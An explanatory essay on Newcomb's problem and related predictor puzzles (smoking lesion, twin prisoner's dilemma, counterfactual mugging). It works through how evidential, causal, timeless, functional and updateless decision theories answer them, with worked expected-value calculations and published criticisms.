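# Newcomb's Problem and Other Predictor Problems as Motivation for Updateless Decision Theory

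## The predictor problems on Wei Dai's list, and how two standard theories answer them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what each option will lead to. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 on the discussion site LessWrong. An agent who follows UDT judges a response by its value across all the worlds she cared about at the start, including those her observations have since ruled out.

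Most accounts of rational choice discard those worlds, so the proposal needs some motivation. In June 2012 Dai posted a list of the problems that had helped motivate the 2009 version, UDT1, leaving out any that came up later. Dai had recently written several comments saying that UDT was a step towards solving some puzzle, and thought it useful to have the puzzles in one place.

Wei Dai's list has twenty entries. The largest group concerns agents who do not know where they are, what time it is or which copy of themselves they are: the Sleeping Beauty problem, the Doomsday argument, the absent-minded driver, and choices for minds that can copy themselves. Other entries ask what probabilities and decisions are, how to reason about mathematics one has not yet worked out, how to choose if every possible world exists, and how to build a friendly AI. Four entries involve a predictor, a twin or a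 correlated cause: Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion, the prisoner's dilemma and counterfactual mugging. In counterfactual mugging, as the LessWrong post *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes it, agreeing to pay if a coin lands one way also affects what happens if it lands the other way.

Philosophers had argued over the first three problems for decades before UDT existed, mostly over whether evidential decision theory (EDT) or causal decision theory (CDT) answers them correctly.

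### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a Predictor forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box and left the box empty if it expected her to two-box. Its past forecasts have been right 99% of the time. The agent knows all of this, and the Predictor has gone.

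| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a Californian physicist, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick published it in 1969, writing that people divide almost evenly over the answer. On LessWrong the Predictor is usually called Omega. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Omega is a superintelligence from another galaxy that has predicted correctly in all 100 games it has played and flies off before the player chooses.

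### Two formulas for expected utility

Both EDT and CDT tell an agent to maximise expected utility. The expected utility of an act is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(S and A)

Here A is the act, S is a possible state of the world, U is the utility of doing A in that state, and Σ sums over all the states. The probability has to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He wrongly treats passing as a fixed fact, when studying makes it more likely.

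EDT and CDT part over what "P(S if A)" means. Evidential theorists read it as ordinary conditional probability, the probability of the state given the news that the agent does A:

EDT: choose the A with the highest Σ P(S | A) × U(S and A)

Causal theorists object that this counts evidence as if it were influence. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, illustrate the worry with a woman who must pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Anyone who heard that she took the $1 would suspect a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. Yet if she took the $1 with the rest of the world as it is, she would just be poorer. So causal theorists weight outcomes by facts that the act cannot alter. In the version that the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1981, each such fact, K, is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend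 causally on what she does now:

CDT: choose the A with the highest Σ P(K) × U(K and A)

The probability of K is not conditional on the act, because the act has no effect on K. Other formulations of CDT agree on the simple cases. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the contrast between EDT and CDT in statistical terms. Under EDT, the value of A is the average utility among people who in fact do A, while under CDT it is the average utility there would be if an outside intervention made everyone do A.

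### The sums, and the dominance argument

Take each dollar as one unit of utility. An agent who follows EDT reasons that if she one-boxes, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, and if she two-boxes, it is full with probability 0.01:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print the first figure as $999,000 in their passage on EDT, but give the correct figure a few pages later.) However, if she is already certain that she will two-box, one-boxing has probability zero for her, so the conditional probability is undefined and she cannot make the comparison.

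An agent who follows CDT reasons that the box is already either full or empty. Let p be her probability that it is full. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p to her. Two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. This is $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever p is, so she takes both boxes. She does so even if she expects to two-box and therefore thinks the million is probably not there. If she sets p at 0.01, for example, she values two-boxing at $11,000 and one-boxing at $10,000.

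This is a dominance argument. One act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some, and the second row of the payoff table beats the first in both columns. But the student who would not study also had a dominance argument, and it was a bad one, so dominance can only guide choice where the states are in some sense independent of the act. The dispute is over which kind of independence is needed. A causal theorist requires causal independence, which the contents of the box have. An evidential theorist can require probabilistic independence, which the contents lack, and can say that the two-boxer is repeating the student's error. Neither side can use the principle against the other without first assuming its own reading of "independent".

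One-boxers and causal theorists still disagree when the Predictor is perfect. Some one-boxers argue that the choice is then between a million dollars and a thousand, since the other two outcomes cannot happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists reply that a one-boxer who is sure of her million would still have done better by taking both boxes.

Nor does the conflict need anything close to perfection. Let q be the Predictor's accuracy, the same for both choices. Under EDT, one-boxing wins when

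$1,000,000 × q > $1,001,000 × (1 − q) + $1,000 × q

The right-hand side equals $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × q. Moving the q terms to the left gives $2,000,000 × q > $1,001,000, so q must exceed 0.5005. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) works through the case of 90% accuracy, where the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. But EDT and CDT disagree at any accuracy above 50.05%, which is only slightly better than a coin flip, so the problem doesn't require an implausibly good predictor. The threshold is this low because the larger prize is 1,000 times the smaller one.

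### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion is the standard reason not to adopt EDT, even for someone who wants the million in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares credit it to Brian Skyrms (1980). In their version, smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without the lesion. The agent cannot directly observe the lesion or do anything about it. She values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000, and must decide whether to smoke.

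Under CDT she smokes, because smoking does not affect whether she has the lesion and adds $1,000 either way.

Under EDT, she asks what smoking would reveal about whether she has the lesion. The problem does not specify how much more common the lesion is among smokers, so suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of abstainers have it. Her chance of escaping cancer is then 10.8% if she smokes (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) and 89.2% if she refrains. Smoking therefore has an expected value of $109,000 and refraining $892,000, so she gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence that she has the lesion. With these payoffs, she would refrain even if the correlation were much weaker, as long as the lesion were more common among smokers than among abstainers by more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

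Most people who consider the case think she should smoke. Sjölander describes the smoking lesion as relatively uncontroversial and Newcomb's problem as far more disputed. In statistical terms, the evidentialist's mistake, if it is one, is ordinary confounding. A third factor produces the correlation, and the agent acts as though one of its effects caused the other.

Some evidentialists reply that EDT, properly applied, leads her to smoke as well. The lesion presumably works by giving people a taste for cigarettes, and she can notice that taste before she decides. Philosophers call such a signal a "tickle". Noticing it is bad news about her arteries. Once she has noticed it, though, lighting up tells her nothing more:

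P(lesion | urge and smoke) = P(lesion | urge and refrain)

The urge "screens off" the lesion from the act, so the chance of cancer is now the same whether or not she smokes. Smoking is worth $1,000 more, which makes it the better choice under both EDT and CDT.

Some hidden causes do not produce a noticeable feeling, so in the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells offered a more general version, which Huttegger sets out. Eells assumed that a common cause can lead a rational agent to the act only through her beliefs and desires. An agent who knows what she believes and wants (Eells's "metatickle") already has all the evidence that the act could give her. Richard Jeffrey, whose *Logic of Decision* had set out EDT, defended a similar view based on the agent's beliefs at the end of deliberation.

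The defence also supports two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which a one-boxer would not welcome. There, too, the agent's beliefs and desires plausibly cause both her choice and the forecast. As the 2015 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, once she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so she should take both boxes. Huttegger also finds the defence's account of deliberation underdeveloped. Eells's basic argument does not specify whether the relevant beliefs are those the agent starts with or those she forms while deliberating, and Skyrms showed that Eells's and Jeffrey's assumptions do not produce robust agreement between EDT and CDT. Huttegger's own model produces more agreement, with conflict remaining only where an agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her choices.

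### The prisoner's dilemma with a twin

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two people in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Yudkowsky and Soares use payoffs similar in size to those in Newcomb's problem. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares then make the players psychological twins, who know that they reason in the same way and from the same considerations.

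Neither twin can affect the other's choice, so an agent who follows CDT defects, as does her twin, and they leave with $1,000 each. An agent who follows EDT treats her own cooperation as very good evidence that her twin will cooperate, so she cooperates. If she thinks they will choose alike with probability 0.99, her expected payoffs are $990,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting, the same as before.

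That is no coincidence. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are one puzzle in different dress. Lewis recast defecting as taking a transparent box with a thousand dollars in it, and had each prisoner's refusal of the thousand send a million to the partner. Each prisoner then faces three facts:

1. I can have a thousand dollars if I want it.
2. I may also get a million, and nothing I do now affects whether I get it.
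3. I get the million if and only if my partner leaves the thousand alone.

Newcomb's problem shares the first two facts but replaces the third with "if and only if the Predictor forecasts that I leave the thousand alone". Lewis removes this difference in stages. The forecast need not come before the choice, because its early timing only ensures that the choice has no effect on it. Nor does anyone need to make a forecast, as long as the million depends on the result of some process and that result could support a forecast. The best such process is a simulation, in which a replica of the agent is put in a replica of her situation to see what it does. Replicas range from an atom-for-atom copy to marks on paper, and the most easily available one is another human being in the same situation, namely the other prisoner.

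A partner is usually a poor replica, but Lewis calculated that the Predictor's accuracy, averaged over the two choices, only has to exceed 0.5005 for the theories to disagree. A partner therefore only has to be a slightly better guide to one's own choice than a coin. Where even that fails, because the players are too unlike or choose at random, followers of EDT and CDT both defect. The equivalence thus turns many prisoner's dilemmas, though not all, into disputes between the theories, and Lewis thought such dilemmas "deplorably common in real life". Lewis still held that one should take the thousand in both problems, however alike the partners and however reliable the Predictor.

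### One-boxing and smoking

| Problem | What settles the $1,000,000 | The sure $1,000 | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | An earlier forecast | The transparent box | One-box | Two-box |
| Smoking lesion | An arterial lesion | The pleasure of smoking | Refrain (smoke, with a tickle) | Smoke |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | The twin's choice | The gain from defecting | Cooperate | Defect |

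In every row, something the agent's act cannot influence decides whether she gets the million, and she then takes or leaves a thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who drew the distinction between EDT and CDT in 1978, concluded that a rational agent cannot consistently one-box and smoke, because if it makes sense to ignore the unalterable fact in one problem, it makes sense in the other.

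However, agents do best on average if they one-box and smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares also present an argument, taken from Yudkowsky's earlier work, that uses CDT itself to show that the problems differ in a way that matters. A follower of CDT would accept a binding commitment to take only the opaque box if it took effect before the Predictor studied her, since signing would make a full box far more likely. She would decline a binding commitment not to smoke, even one that took effect before any cancer had spread, since signing would do nothing for her health. A causal theorist can accept all of this and still two-box, because the commitment helps to cause the forecast, while the choice comes after it. It can be rational to acquire a disposition even if acting on it later is irrational. So the argument shows a real difference between a Predictor and a lesion, but it leaves open whether an agent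 who never signed anything may act on that difference when she faces the boxes.

Following EDT when there is a predictor and CDT when there is not would give both answers, but it only writes the preferred verdicts into the rule and gives no guidance on the next unfamiliar case. An evidentialist could distinguish the cases less arbitrarily by saying that the smoker can feel her urge, while the one-boxer feels nothing that would reveal the forecast. But then the answers depend on what an agent can notice about herself, and if the lesion worked without any noticeable urge, she would again refuse to smoke. Neither approach provides a single rule, stated without mention of boxes or cigarettes, that gives an agent a reason to take one box and the same kind of reason to smoke.

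## Choosing the output of a computation: timeless and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky built timeless decision theory (TDT) on the difference between a good enough predictor, which models how the agent reasons, and a lesion, which does not. An agent who follows TDT treats her choice as the output of a computation and assumes the output is the same wherever that computation runs, including inside the Predictor. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a later, more formal statement of the same idea, written up by Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group.

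### What the precommitment argument asks for

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) had already made the argument about binding commitments and taken it further. A follower of CDT would pay to bind herself to one box before the forecast, yet she takes both boxes if she reaches the choice unbound. People who resolve on one box in advance and people who choose it on the spot do equally well, because the Predictor foresees both. She could therefore get the same benefit without paying if she had a different way of choosing.

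EDT has the opposite fault, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a problem called Newcomb's Soda. In a double-blind trial, half the subjects drink a soda that gives them an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream, and half drink one that does the same for vanilla. Each subject then picks one ice cream. Those who drank the chocolate soda later receive $1,000,000 whatever they eat, and anyone who eats vanilla receives an extra $1,000. In past trials, 90% of the people who ate each flavor had drunk the soda that causes a craving for it.

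A follower of EDT who chooses with the ice cream in front of her values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she eats chocolate. If she could commit before drinking any soda, her choice would be no evidence about which soda she will get. Vanilla would then be worth $501,000 to her and chocolate $500,000, so she would choose vanilla.

Someone who takes one box and eats vanilla would make the same choices in advance as on the spot. Yudkowsky posed both problems to four friends who were new to them. Three took one box, and all four settled on vanilla, though one first said chocolate. Four people are far too few to establish anything, but the combination of one box and vanilla evidently has some natural appeal.

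Yudkowsky admits that the argument from commitments barely hides the real disagreement, which is over whether it matters that resolving early to one-box helps cause the million to be there. He also admits that the case against CDT has not yet been made. Still, the argument gives one-boxers a goal, which is to find a rule that leads an agent to do, without any commitment, what she would have committed herself to do.

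### A node for the computation

In his 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky says that an agent should choose as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation she carries out, including in every other run or simulation of it. To make sense of this, she needs to represent "logical uncertainty", which is uncertainty about what follows from things she already knows.

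Suppose a calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both machines but have not worked out the answer. Someone reliable tells you that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a probability of 50%. In an ordinary causal graph, where arrows run from causes to effects, two events that do not affect each other can be correlated only through their common causes, and you already know the full state of both machines. The graph therefore implies that the two displays are independent and that the chance of both showing 669,186 is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, when the correct figure is obviously 50%.

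Yudkowsky fixes the graph by adding a node for the answer to 678 × 987, with an arrow to each calculator's display. The node represents the result of arithmetic you have not done. Not knowing that result makes the displays correlated in your beliefs, just as not knowing the state of a common cause would. Using the node doesn't require believing that numbers exist somewhere and physically affect calculators.

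TDT adds a node of the same kind for the agent's own decision. Take Andy, an agent who runs on a computer and can be copied exactly. At 7 a.m. the Predictor copies Andy, puts the copy through the choice, and fills the opaque box if the copy takes one box. At 8 a.m. Andy chooses. The node for the output of Andy's decision process has one arrow to the copy's choice, which determines what is in the box, and another to Andy's choice at 8. In the notation of the 2009 post, slightly tidied:

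TDT: choose the A with the highest Σ P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe) × U(O)

O is an outcome, and "X □→ Y" means "if X were true, Y would be true". If the computation outputs one-boxing, the predictor's copy did too, so the million is in the opaque box.

Yudkowsky argues that causal theorists already reason like this about everyone else. In his example, Bob follows CDT and watches a thousand games. Whenever a player takes only one box, Bob correctly expects that box to be full. On his own turn, he switches to a causal graph in which his choice has no causes. He imagines that he and his simulated copy run the same computation but get different results, which he knows is impossible.

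The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal, which rejected it, and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He denies that a causal theorist has to imagine anything impossible. When she considers taking one box, she imagines her decision function returning "one box" and the Predictor having made a mistake, which a fallible predictor can do. This is a good answer for the usual 99% accurate Predictor, but it is weaker in Andy's case, where only a hardware fault could cause an error.

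TDT does not beat CDT in every setting, as a comment under the 2009 post showed. Omega runs a prisoner's dilemma among AIs that follow TDT, and you may enter your own AI. Two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. If you enter an AI that follows CDT, each of Omega's AIs has a half chance of meeting it and a half chance of meeting another TDT agent. Omega's AIs get 2.5 on average if they cooperate. If they defect, so does every opponent, and they get 1. So they cooperate, your AI defects, and you get 6, whereas an entrant following TDT would have got 5. Yudkowsky replied that TDT was meant for problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent decides, not on the algorithm she uses to decide. In this game the payoff also depends on the algorithm, because the other players respond to it.

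### Subjunctive dependence and FDT's equation

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) singled out two ideas for further work. One was choosing whole policies, and the other was "logical counterfactuals", which are about what would be true if a computation had a different output. FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, is mainly an account of how to decide with logical counterfactuals.

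Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. The calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune are an example, and they would still agree if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently. Causal dependence is a special case, as when a scribe copies down a calculator's answer and would have written something else if the answer had been different. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, there is no subjunctive dependence, because the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green.

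In Newcomb's problem, the agent computes her decision function, and the Predictor has an accurate model of it. Her act and the forecast therefore both depend on the function's output, though the forecast depends on it less closely if the model is imperfect.

The formal version borrows a tool from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Given a causal graph, the operation do(X = x) sets the variable X to the value x, cuts the arrows leading into X, and recalculates everything downstream of it. Everything else stays as it was. Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT as the same operation on different nodes:

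CDT: choose the a with the highest E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: choose the a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E(V | …) is the expected value of the outcome, P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph and x is what she has observed. (The equations also treat observations differently, but in the problems below she observes nothing that matters.) Under CDT she operates on the node for her physical act, whereas under FDT she operates on the node for the output of her decision function, given P, G and x. Her FDT graph therefore contains a variable for the result of the calculation she is doing. She can refer to this result without knowing what it is, so the definition is not circular.

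In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent intervenes on her act, which doesn't change the forecast, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead, as before. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision function. Arrows run from that output to both her act and the forecast, which determines what is in the opaque box. Setting the output to "one box" makes the probability that this box is full 0.99, and setting it to "two boxes" makes it 0.01. The expected values are therefore the same as under EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so she takes one box.

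She still one-boxes even though she can see that she is about to do so, is therefore 99% sure that the million is there, and could take another thousand as well. To evaluate two-boxing, she has to imagine her decision function returning "two boxes", and in that scenario the box is probably empty. When she imagines acting differently, she also imagines that an accurate forecast would have been different, without believing that her choice sends a signal into the past.

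**The twins.** Both players compute the same function, so the graph has an arrow from the function's output to each player's act. Setting the output to "cooperate" makes both cooperate, and setting it to "defect" makes both defect, which is far worse for her. She therefore cooperates, as she would under EDT, but without assuming that every correlation between her act and the world would hold if she chose differently.

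**The smoking lesion.** The lesion works by making people like smoking, so Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent two possible sets of preferences. With the lesion she values smoking at $1,000, and without it she slightly dislikes smoking. She cannot tell which set she has. Different preferences make for different decision functions, and the lesion determines which of the two controls her body. Let p be her probability of having the lesion, and q her probability that the function for people without it would return "smoke". With the payoffs and cancer rates given earlier, her chance of avoiding cancer is worth $10,000 with the lesion and $990,000 without it. Suppose that she is in fact running the function of someone who likes smoking. She compares:

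- Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)
- Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The value of p is the same in both lines because no arrow runs from the output of her decision function to the lesion. Smoking is better by p × $1,000, so she smokes.

So FDT gives both one-boxing and smoking from a single equation. However, the smoking result is less significant than it looks, as Yudkowsky and Soares admit. They call the lesion problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to drop it. The problem requires the agent to be ignorant of her own desires. And if everyone around her followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion.

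They offer a cleaner case against EDT. An agent can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If she believes that she nearly always takes the $1, then taking the $100 would be strong evidence of a cosmic ray, and so of a net loss of $900. Under EDT she therefore takes the $1, which confirms her belief, whereas under CDT or FDT she takes the $100.

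Yudkowsky and Soares also argue against CDT with a case that does not rely on intuitions about boxes. Death, who predicts people perfectly, tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or spend $1,000 fleeing to Aleppo. Death will be wherever she goes, so under FDT she stays and saves the money. Under CDT, she treats Death's location as unaffected by her choice, so fleeing looks better when she expects to stay, and staying looks better when she expects to flee. Someone then offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death cannot predict. Using it would give her a 50% chance of survival, which she values at $1,000,000. The CDT agent declines because, by her reckoning, one of the two cities already offers at least even odds. Schwarz replies that most causal theorists would not accept that CDT gets such cases wrong, and that he knows of no case in which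 CDT, properly spelled out, gives a bad verdict.

### Supposing the impossible

FDT needs the graph G, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to construct it. They wanted an operator that revises an agent's probabilities on the supposition that some logical statement is true, but could not define one, so they assume that the agent already has a correct graph and apply Pearl's operation to it. Pearl also worked out how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment. No such method exists for dependence on computations, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe finding one as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. In the worked cases, then, the verdicts follow by calculation from arrows that they drew by hand, connecting the decision function to the forecast but not to the lesion.

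The difficulty is that logic fixes a function's output. If an agent's decision function returns "one box" on a given input, its returning "two boxes" on that input is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equaling something other than 7336. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent must therefore reason from a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible.

She cannot avoid this impossible supposition by asking what would happen if she used a different function, because the Predictor modelled the one she actually has. For the forecast to match her act, she would have to imagine the Predictor forecasting as if her actual function behaved like the substitute, which is the same supposition.

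Yudkowsky and Soares regard the problem as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason well about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may be impossible. But the mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true. An agent who follows FDT in Newcomb's problem is nearly certain that her function returns "one box", and she still has to suppose that it doesn't, which is more like asking what would follow if a theorem were false.

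Schwarz presses this point with the example of proof by contradiction, in which mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows from it. If an agent did the same with "my decision function returns two boxes", she could derive that the opaque box is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square. Her probabilities would also be incoherent, because she would presumably stay certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out. This undermines the FDT paper's claim that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce carries over to FDT. The theorem derives expected-utility maximisation from more basic constraints on preference and belief, but it assumes that probabilities remain coherent under supposition.

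Schwarz also wonders why the supposition has to be impossible. "I am the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem" is an ordinary claim that could be true or false, and supposing it might serve the same purpose.

Another question is how far a change in the output should spread. Schwarz imagines someone deciding whether to have children. She knows that children would make her miserable, but she would rather exist in misery than not exist. She also has reason to think that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "no children", she would probably never have been born, so under FDT she has children and is miserable. A follower of CDT in her position has no children and a better life. One commenter on the blog answered that FDT still does better, because it makes her more likely to exist. Schwarz could see no meaningful statistical sense in which that was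 true.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) adds that the laws of nature depend on mathematics, so the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 might contain no atoms, and therefore no boxes of money. MacAskill concludes that without an account of what changes and what stays fixed, FDT is more a "promissory note" than a new decision theory.

In the comments on MacAskill's post, Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, conceded that the difficulty would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it, but argued that none can. Followers of EDT run into it when they can prove in advance what they will do, since they then have to condition on something they know to be false. Demski also argued that CDT inherits the problem because physics is mathematics. Another commenter objected that a physical system can have well-defined causal counterfactuals, which one finds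 by changing its state at a given moment and working out what follows. Demski then withdrew the argument about CDT. That leaves CDT in a better position than FDT, at least for now, because CDT's followers can say how to obtain their graph.

Researchers have made some progress on assigning probabilities to unsettled mathematical claims. Demski pointed to logical induction, which keeps many of the virtues of ordinary probability without requiring the agent to know everything that her beliefs entail. This partly answers the worry about coherence. But Demski acknowledged that logical induction had so far produced only a conditional closer in spirit to EDT, not the counterfactuals that FDT needs.

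### Whether two machines run the same algorithm

Even with a theory of counterpossibles, an agent would need to know which parts of the world run her decision function. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about this. Suppose a foreign calculator is identical to an ordinary one except that its minus signs are reversed, so it shows –5 where the ordinary one shows 5, and 5 where the ordinary one shows –5. Nothing inside the machines determines whether they run the same algorithm, because that depends on what the minus sign means in the foreign country. If it means what it means here, the foreign machine works out the sum and then reverses its sign, which is a different algorithm. If people there write a minus sign for positive numbers and leave it off for negative ones, the two machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

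If so, whether the Predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm also depends on how one interprets the simulation. She should take one box under one interpretation and both under another. A definition of computation on which a process runs any algorithm that its states can be mapped onto would be too permissive. Some part of the US economy might then happen to match her decision function, and she would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

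The FDT paper offers little in response to this. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are agnostic about what computations ultimately are, and that people are already fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them.

A commenter on MacAskill's post gave a more direct answer. The two calculators are isomorphic, meaning each state of one corresponds to a state of the other, and an agent can use that correspondence without deciding whether the algorithms are "really" the same. If her simulation answers in French, the relevant facts are that it returns "deux boîtes" whenever she returns "two boxes", and that the Predictor leaves the box empty when it does. The problem itself shows which reading of the simulation's output to use, because only one reading connects that output to the money.

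This deals well with the calculators. It helps less when nobody has specified how the forecast leads to the payoff, and it does not by itself rule out the accidental match with the economy, which Demski agreed a satisfactory account would have to do. He suggested that agents could treat the dependence graph like their prior probabilities, as a subjective starting point on which reasonable people may differ, though he granted that less indeterminacy is better. He also thought that anyone who explains minds in terms of computation needs facts about which computations are running, if only to say which creatures are suffering.

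According to Demski, MIRI researchers left FDT vague partly on purpose, because they intended the name to cover a family of theories. He considered UDT the more concrete member of that family. He argued that UDT is fully defined and needs no counterpossibles for a single player whose situation can be written as a tree of chance events and choices.

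## Choosing a policy before updating: updateless decision theory

UDT and TDT differ mainly in what an agent does with her observations. *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a LessWrong post by Vladimir Nesov, poses a problem for which they give different answers. Omega appears and says that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, so it wants $100 from you. Had the coin landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. Omega is honest and predicts you perfectly. You first heard of the game after the toss, so you could not commit in advance, and you will never meet Omega again. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly all branches of a quantum multiverse, so almost no other version of you collects the prize.

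Before the toss, being someone who pays on tails is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. After the toss, paying just makes you $100 poorer. An agent who follows CDT or EDT refuses, and so, on a straightforward reading, does one who follows TDT. She accepts that Omega's forecast depends on the output of her computation. But TDT's formula takes the rest of the universe as given, including the coin, and a better payoff on heads is worth nothing to someone who now gives heads a probability of zero. (The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists TDT's answer as undefined, and reports Yudkowsky's view that one should pay if the game will recur.)

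In *Updateless Decision Theory*, Abram Demski and Joshua Fox call CDT and EDT dynamically inconsistent here because their followers would have wanted to commit to paying. An EDT agent would agree to pay if Omega asked her at any time before she saw the coin, but a CDT agent would agree only if Omega asked before examining her, as in Newcomb's problem.

A symmetric version of the game makes the cost of refusing easier to see. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. You gain $9,900 if you always pay and nothing if you always refuse. In Nesov's game, however, a person who pays on tails is certainly worse off. The symmetric game supports paying in that case only if an agent should give weight to an outcome she knows did not happen.

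### UDT1 and its world programs

Wei Dai set out UDT1 in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, partly because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish TDT soon. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code, S. The algorithm receives an input, X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output, Y. A possible world is a program that runs S at certain points. If S returns Y on input X, every program that runs S or a logically equivalent algorithm on X receives Y at that point and continues accordingly.

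The agent cares about how a whole list of such programs turns out. Since she cannot work out every consequence of an output, Dai gives her a "mathematical intuition", a module that estimates how likely each outcome is, given each output. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule more formally:

UDT1: on input X, return the Y with the highest Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

E is a full account of how all the programs run, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the module gives to E if the algorithm S returns Y on input X. The agent uses X to identify which of S's outputs she is choosing. She never deletes the worlds that X rules out or rescales the probabilities of the rest.

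Newcomb's problem with a perfect Predictor is a program that runs S twice on the same input:

1. Run S. If it returns "one box", put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. Otherwise leave the box empty.
2. Run S again. Pay out whatever is in the opaque box, plus $1,000 if S returns "two boxes".

Both runs of S return the same output, so the program pays $1,000,000 if S returns "one box" and $1,000 if it returns "two boxes". S therefore returns "one box". The prisoner's dilemma with a twin can also be written as a program that runs S twice. In the smoking lesion problem, the program assigns the lesion at random, without running S. The lesion can still influence smoking through the urge it adds to X, but returning "smoke" gains $1,000 and does not change who has the lesion.

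Dai's program for counterfactual mugging starts the agent with $100 and runs once for each side of the coin. On one side it asks S for the money, and on the other it predicts what S would have returned. (Dai has Omega ask on heads. The table keeps Nesov's version, in which it asks on tails.)

| | S pays on tails | S refuses on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Coin lands tails | $0 | $100 |
| Coin lands heads | $10,100 | $100 |
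| Average | $5,050 | $100 |

S therefore pays. Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect for paying to be the better policy. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q, paying is worth $50 + $5,000 × q and refusing is worth $5,100 − $5,000 × q, so paying is better whenever q exceeds 0.505.

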